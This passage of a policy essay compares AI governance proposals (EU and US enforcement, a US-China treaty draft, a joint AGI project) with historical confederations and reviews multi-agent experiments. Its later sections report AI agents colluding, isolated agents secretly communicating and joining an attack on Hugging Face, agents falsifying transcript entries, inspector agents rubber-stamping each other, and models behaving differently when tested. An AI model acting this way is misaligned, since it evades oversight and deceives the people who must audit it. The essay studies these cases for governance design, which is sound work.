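The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that fines will come slowly. It has supervised them under the Digital Services Act since April 2023 and has preliminarily found breaches in 20 cases. By late 2026 it had fined only AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million), according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission says that its decisions must stand up in court and that it would rather see better services than collect fines.

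Other parts of the AI Act rely on many more enforcers. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. National authorities and the AI Office share its enforcement, and people can go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Like the importer in *Van Gend en Loos*, a victim has a reason to complain. A dangerous training run may have no victim until it is too late, so enforcement has to come from inspectors or employees who speak out.

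American states have passed laws that bind companies too. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has its own. The federal government disputes the states' power to do this. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it found too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

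Trump and the heads of six technology firms signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, in which the firms promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is weaker than even Congress's requisitions on the states in the 1780s, which were legally binding.

The United States and China have not agreed to limit their AI. In September they agreed to exchange views on its risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges can still reduce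 the kind of distrust that helped cause the American states' defaults in the 1780s. They cannot help when a government prefers to race, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

### A treaty run by two powers

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better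 training methods.

An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. Its members would pay for the regular budget on a scale they set themselves. The council could also amend the treaty. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

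The vetoes would make it easy to stop training but hard to punish violations. Inspectors from the United States or China could block a large training run in the other country. But a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's consensus, as would a finding that a member had broken the treaty, so either country could block a case against itself. The EU, by contrast, bars an accused government from voting on its own case, although Hungary and Poland got around this by promising to protect each other.

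Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely on their own intelligence services as well. The treaty would forbid them from obstructing each other's satellites, and it would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If a country found credible evidence that another was building superintelligence, it could act without the council's permission. Except in an emergency, the treaty calls for sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations first. The country could then launch cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres, and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

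The German Confederation is the closest historical match to the AI agreement, because it also had two dominant members and many small ones. A country could withdraw from the agreement after twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Small countries would have no vote and would lose a great deal by leaving. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, members fare worst under these conditions.

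Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's controls, but they think the present course is more dangerous. Without a treaty, they argue, a private company could build superintelligence, and between one and ten people could end up controlling it. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. But it gives small countries no reason to accept this council over one in which they could vote.

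Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a similar limit on training should end. He assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so a great power would keep to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation. He recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider started to build one, the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. However, a short notice period gives the countries that stay less protection from one that leaves.

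Finke would also set an initial period for the limit, during which a new organization would work out when it was safe to relax the limit. He surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly covered how a single country could leave.

### A joint project with weighted votes

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that governments build AGI together. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would develop the AGI under contract.

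Members would pay by buying shares, and the shares would determine their votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent. Non-founding members could buy another 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries that stopped training the most advanced models themselves. This avoids the main weakness of requisitions, because a member that does not pay gets no shares.

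A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. On those questions, sharing control would not reduce the risk of autocracy that MacAskill and Hadshar calculate, since one leader would be enough. The most important decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' consent might matter more than the votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent and the treaty did not fix the American share of the vote, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, just over two-thirds. It would still need five other founders to agree.

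The plan also divides physical control, much as the early American union divided its armed forces. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and six of the nine would have to cooperate to use them. These precautions are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had succeeded, but most of them would have to work on American soil, against a government with a strong motive to break them.

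Countries that kept training advanced models outside the project would lose all AI-related trade with it, while those that stopped would get cheap access and a share of the profits. Bostrom's self-enforcing code similarly treats followers better than outsiders. This approach would put more pressure on a small economy than on China, which Forethought would invite to join, but not as a founder.

The nearest historical case is the Dutch union, in which Holland paid more than half of the common costs but each province had one vote. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* bases its design for a joint AGI project on Intelsat, an international satellite organization founded in 1964, though it does not claim that a joint project is the right approach. The United States began with about 61 per cent of Intelsat under interim rules, and the permanent agreements of the 1970s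 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. It is encouraging that a dominant member gave up control, but other countries could build their own satellites, which may have strengthened their bargaining position. The AGI project would also have interim rules, which members would replace by 2045 or within five years of building AGI, whichever came first. By then the United States might have little to fear from refusing to replace them.

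A third proposal would leave development to companies. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests that investors around the world buy shares in these companies, which would operate under stronger corporate governance and government rules for safe development. This would be easier to arrange quickly than a treaty. But foreign shareholders would depend on a company's home government not to seize it, which would leave that government with most of the real power.

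### Would federal designs carry over?

Shared rules on AI are in one respect easier to enforce than the taxes and troop levies of earlier unions, because developing the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that only a few firms can make. A regulator can therefore inspect a data centre or fine a company, whereas Congress in the 1780s had to ask thirteen state legislatures for money and soldiers.

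That advantage has limits, because governments back large companies. The Commission fined X in December 2025, and later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. A government might also run a secret project itself, and then only the government could be punished. Scher and colleagues doubt that any state has a large secret AI facility today but think this could change. Their treaty would also leave most penalties for companies and researchers to national law.

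The imbalance of power is a greater obstacle. Austria and Prussia destroyed their confederation when the vote went against one of them, and a treaty that depends on Washington and Beijing would face the same danger with nuclear weapons on both sides. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without these two countries, so its rules should reflect their power. This is a reason to give each of them a veto, but it doesn't settle what happens when one cheats. The threat of air strikes is believable against a weak state but far less so against a nuclear power.

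Scher and colleagues mention a more promising penalty, although their draft does not require it. Manufacturers could build new chips with locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing a licence. If one country broke the agreement, the others could decline to renew, much as the EU withholds funds instead of trying to collect a fine. This would be less dangerous than a bombing raid and could start with a few data centres. But each side would have to trust the other not to switch off its chips in an unrelated quarrel, and the locks would not affect chips that a country made secretly.

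Rapid technical progress also makes fixed limits unreliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year, so a fixed limit would soon allow dangerous models. An average EU infringement case takes almost three years, by which time a developer would need only about one twenty-seventh of the computation. The draft treaty therefore lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the council has to approve the change. This is much faster than any procedure in the older confederations. The treaty's research restrictions are meant to slow the improvement in methods, but they would be harder to check than limits on chips, since a few researchers can work on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty might not hold if a very different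 method of building AI succeeded.

The EU relies on national judges to enforce its common rules, but neither the draft treaty nor Forethought's plan could rely on them, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Under the draft treaty, the council would settle disputes, and a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough that the accuser will wait before attacking, but they concede that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

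They also suggest building trust in stages, starting with declarations and hotlines, then advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. The United States, Britain and France had no common court with the Soviet Union either, yet arms control made some progress. That progress was easy to undo. The United States left its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia dropped its remaining limits on those missiles in 2025. On AI, Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to set up the channel for reporting incidents and, in 2024, to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

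## AI agents as members, subjects and enforcers

The draft treaty and Forethought's plan treat AI as something that governments and companies control. But companies are beginning to let AI agents negotiate and trade for them, so a union may also have to deal with the agents themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it federated governance when several organizations put agents into a shared environment under a common, binding framework.

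An AI agent could have three roles in a federal or confederal union. As a member, it would vote on common rules, so the union would need to be able to recognize it from one meeting to the next and count it once. As a subject, it would have to obey those rules, so the union would need to be able to trace a breach to the right agent and impose a penalty that changes what the agent or its owner does. As an official, it would look for breaches or judge disputes, so it would have to be independent of those it watches, and others would need to be able to check its findings and dismiss it.

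### Written rules and enforced ones

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested agents as subjects of different sets of rules. Two agents ran rival firms and chose how much of two goods to produce each round. Firms in such a market can keep prices high by specializing in different goods. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules.

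With no rules, the firms colluded severely in 50 per cent of runs. A written ban on collusion in their instructions only reduced this to 44.4 per cent, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The researchers then added a program that warned firms, fined them between 35 and 100 per cent of a round's profits, and could suspend them from the market. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent, which fits Hamilton's view that a command without a penalty is only advice. The program issued 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times.

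The result probably overstates how competitive the markets became. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by market concentration and specialization, the same two things the program looked for. Total profits fell by only about 16 per cent, and the fines may explain part of that. They accept that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. They also ran each set of rules separately, so nobody knows whether the firms would have kept competing if the fines had stopped halfway.

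Agents seem much less willing to enforce rules on one another at their own expense. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a contribution game. Each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent and was shared equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to deduct three from another member or to give it one.

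Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment of the same kind, and almost always chose the group with sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 5.4 and chose that group 28 per cent of the time. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas Llama and GPT-4o cooperated while using almost only rewards. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that, in a related game, the power to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

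Agents also avoid including penalties when they write the rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares constitutions that agents agreed among themselves with ones that an outside optimizer developed. In a contribution game, the optimizer arrived at a rule that players should spend a token to punish anyone they saw give less than 10. One group of agents wrote that everyone must contribute at least 1 per cent of their wealth and that any shortfall would be deducted automatically, but the simulation had no mechanism for deducting it. The Articles of Confederation similarly required states to contribute funds but gave Congress no power to make them pay.

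### Agents as lawmakers

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents write laws that were enforced automatically. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round. Their laws were short computer programs, which they tested on a copy of the game and passed by majority vote. Once passed, the programs ran every round. Rehm ran the experiment with eight models from four companies.

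When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws raised survival only from zero to 2.5 per cent. Agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but when the ballot named the member to be removed, only 1.6 per cent of such laws passed. A shared reserve of 100 units at the start raised survival in the poor fishery to 27.5 per cent, mostly because agents voted to share it out and no longer had to remove anyone. When one agent could pass laws alone, survival was 15 per cent.

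Rehm then put the same removal law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot showed who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen in a later crisis and the ballot named nobody. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, though most of them described the removal in their own words. In a union with agents as voting members, whoever designs the ballot would therefore have considerable power.

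*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah 2026) tested how unequal power among AI agents affects a shared resource. Four agents drew on a pool that doubled after each round, up to a ceiling. When all four were equal and ran on GPT-5, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run. It also lasted when one agent, the "boss", moved last but could take no more than the others. When the last agent was a "king" who could take everything left, the pool collapsed in every run, after about four rounds on average. Other models behaved differently. GPT-4o-mini agents exhausted the pool even with a boss, while GPT-4o agents sustained it even under a king.

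Leaders who have to persuade can help a group. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let agents elect a leader whose policy guided the group, while each agent still decided how much to take. Groups with elected leaders lasted more than twice as long, and their welfare scores were 55 per cent higher.

### Leaving one centre for another

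*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) examines whether the freedom to leave stops a leader from exploiting members. Thirty agents running on GPT-6 Luna could stay independent or join a group under a leader. Members split a fixed cost of 1 per round equally, and each gave up control worth 0.6 a round. The smallest group worth joining had three members, because each then saved two-thirds a round, more than the 0.6 given up. The leader could take 0.4 a round from a member, who could leave only after five rounds.

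If a member leaves a group of m, the leader's share of the cost rises by

1/(m − 1) − 1/m = 1/(m(m − 1)).

This extra loss shrinks quickly as the group grows. The game has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so a leader gains about 1.96 by taking from one member for five rounds. If the leader loses that member permanently, it loses about 2.26 over the rest of the game in a group of seven. In a group of eight it loses only about 1.70, so it gains more than it loses by exploiting the member. For the threat of leaving to deter exploitation in every group, the thirty agents must be divided into at least five groups.

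In ten simulations, at least two groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of 200 periods. Groups kept growing, losing members and re-forming, and some grew to 14. When the agents began as independents, leaders kept 92 per cent of the gains from cooperation. When all thirty began under one leader, the members were collectively worse off than they would have been alone. Exploited members always left, but they often came back or others replaced them, so a departure hurt the leader less than it does in the model. *From Firms to Computation* argues that a system with many centres is harder to capture because a manipulator has to overcome many vetoes, but in these simulations competition between centres did not stop leaders from exploiting their members.

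### How far the games carry

These games have two to thirty agents, each with a few permitted moves. Economists have written about them for decades, so models may recognize them from their training data. Some of the models tested are also out of date. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models that reason at length cooperate less, but they tested o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and early 2025. Rehm tested newer models and found that extended reasoning raised survival in the poorest fishery from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent.

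However, newer models are not reliably better behaved. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave the larger GPT-6 Sol the situations that Luna's leaders had faced, Sol chose to exploit more members in 42 per cent of them, against 32 per cent for Luna. Sol's explanations often mentioned that new members would replace those who left. That enforced rules work better than written ones is among the firmer findings, because it held for all six combinations of models that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried, but it comes from markets with only two firms.

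### Voters that can be copied

Federal constitutions assume that members can be counted. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that an owner can copy an AI agent at almost no cost. Suppose five agents have one vote each and decide by simple majority. Agent A then starts adding copies that always vote with it. The table shows how often one side's choice settles the result if every other agent is equally likely to vote yes or no.

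| A and its copies | All votes | Votes needed | How often A's choice is decisive | How often each other agent's is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 100% | 0% |

With three of the seven votes, A has 43 per cent of the total but is decisive seven times out of eight. With five of the nine, it can decide every vote alone.

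If AI agents could vote in a union, an owner could gain votes by running more of them. Serbia gained votes in a similar way in Yugoslavia when it took over those of its two provinces. Unions usually guard against this by letting existing members decide whom to admit, as Congress does with new American states. A union that included agents could give each owner one vote, however many agents it ran, but it would have to find out who controlled each agent, and an owner could set up new companies to get more votes. The problem is much smaller if only states vote and agents merely act for them, because founding a new state is slow and other states have to recognize it.

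### Inspectors that fail together

Inspectors that are copies of one AI model also make poor checks on one another. Extra safeguards help most when they fail independently, and copies may all have the same blind spot.

Running leaders on different models offers some protection against their all choosing to exploit members. Luna and Sol, both made by OpenAI, agreed on whether to exploit further members in 66 per cent of situations, only somewhat more than the roughly 53 per cent expected if each had decided independently at its own average rate. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not test whether leaders running on the same model make the same choices. Using different models also does not necessarily prevent collusion. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, when there were no rules, agents running on models from different companies colluded about as much as two agents running on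 the same model.

Agents that developers try to keep apart can also start working together. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group.

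These agents were taking a security test, and many had impossible tasks, which gave them a shared reason to cheat. Agents whose job was to inspect others might have behaved differently. One agent called the plan malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. Still, a union could not assume that its inspectors were independent just because their developer had meant to separate them.

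*Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies a task similar to inspection, in which pairs of agents accept or reject each other's work. Two Gemini agents agreed to accept any conclusion that seemed reasonable, because they could not send each other their full logs. In a small test with GPT-6 Luna, pairs kept approving each other's work after the experimenters announced that the reward for it had ended, even when the experimenters deleted the instruction to maximize reward. Habits of collusion may outlast the incentive that created them, so a union that corrected its inspectors' incentives might also have to replace the inspectors.

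### Penalties and loyalties

A penalty deters only if the offender loses something by it. Idowu and colleagues list several penalties for agents, including lower scores, loss of tools and exclusion from a market. But a developer could escape an exclusion by changing 1 per cent of a model's parameters and releasing it under a new name. It is also hard to prove which agent caused a joint breach. The fines in the two-firm markets worked on agents instructed to maximize profit, and agents with other instructions might ignore them. Fining the owner would be safer, because the owner stays the same when the agent is renamed. But this again raises the problem of making powerful companies and governments pay.

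Idowu and colleagues also suggest rewarding agents that report collusion. Competition authorities already do this with companies. In 2016 the European Commission spared the truck maker MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed a price-fixing cartel. The method relies on members caring more about their own fate than the group's, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack put the group first.

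Federal unions also benefit from divided loyalties, as when Bosnia's Serb member of the Yugoslav presidency refused to vote with Milošević's bloc. An AI agent's owner can write its loyalties into its instructions. In Rehm's poorest fishery, agents voted for their own removal 91 per cent of the time when a note reminded them of their duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time when it told them to act in their own interest. The threat of removal would do little to deter an agent so easily persuaded to accept it, and such an agent would be a poor defender of anyone's rights against the person who wrote its instructions.

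### Records that others can check

One advantage of agents over human members and officials is that an examiner can put the same case to an agent thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, as Rehm did with 5,760 ballots. No court could test a candidate for judge so thoroughly. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues discuss.

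Code can also enforce rules automatically and in the same way for everyone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published their rules and penalties as a fixed list and kept a log to which the program could only add entries, so a fined firm could in principle check that the program had followed the list. They detected violations with an ordinary program that used fixed thresholds, not a language model. Such a program is easier to audit and harder to persuade, but it cannot judge a case its designers did not foresee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a looser arrangement without a central authority, in which participants voluntarily adopt shared identity systems and cryptographic certificates. A certificate could help with counting and tracing agents by proving which one is acting, but it does not prove how that agent will behave.

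The agents' own records are not fully trustworthy. METR's investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than any inquiry could get from human suspects. But agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

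METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from METR's published report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. One reader on LessWrong criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of American transport accident investigators. The reader suggested a law compelling companies to cooperate after serious incidents.
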